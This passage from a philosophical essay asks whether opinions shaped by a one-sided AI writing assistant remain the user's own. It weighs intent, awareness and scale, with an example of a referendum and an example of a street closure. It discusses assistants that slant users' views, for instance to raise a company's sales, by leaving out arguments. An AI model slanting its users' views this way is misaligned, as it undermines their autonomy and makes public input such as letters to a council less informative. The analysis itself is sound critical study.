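Mele's discussion of children shows that this reply is only partly right. A boy like Mickey doesn't choose his first values, but he learns from the results of acting on them and adjusts his behaviour. Mele thinks this gives him some control over his values, though not enough to make him morally responsible for them. Overnight manipulation removes even this limited control. Education and friendship usually leave time for such adjustments, and so might an assistant used for years, if its user sometimes learned where its suggestions had misled her.

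One common answer is that teachers and friends have better intentions. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, treats influence as manipulation when it exploits people's thinking or feelings mainly to serve the designer's purposes rather than the interests those people would have on reflection. On this account, a slanted assistant that increased a company's sales would be manipulative, while a teacher who made a pupil more tolerant usually would not. But an assistant may favour one side by accident, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to judge influence with no identifiable human intention behind it. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less for whether the writer's new opinion is her own, since an accidental slant hides the same arguments from her as a deliberate one.

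The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another common distinction. Manipulation works without a person's full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. The report adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Using authentic endorsement to identify manipulation risks circular reasoning, because the usual reason to doubt that an endorsement is authentic is that the person may have been manipulated.

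Scale is a better reason to treat assistants differently. Suppose 1,000 people each discuss a referendum with a different friend. The friends are evenly split between the two sides, and each has a one in ten chance of persuading the person they talk to. About 50 people move each way, so the result stays the same. If all 1,000 instead use an equally persuasive assistant that favours one side, about 100 move towards that side.

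It also matters how many other sources a person has. Someone with a one-sided friend usually hears different arguments from other friends, at work or in the news. But if she uses the same assistant to draft her letters, look up the news and resolve her doubts, she may never hear the arguments it leaves out. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that influence can accumulate over long use, though the co-writing experiments couldn't test this because each involved a single writing task.

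If an assistant tells a woman only four advantages of closing the main street, her opinion has the same basis as if her brother had mentioned only those four. Whether the opinion is her own therefore doesn't depend on how many other people use the same assistant. Their number does affect how easily she can find out what was left out, and how much a council learns from residents' letters. If 1,000 residents write in favour of closure after using the same assistant, their letters may contain little more information than one letter.
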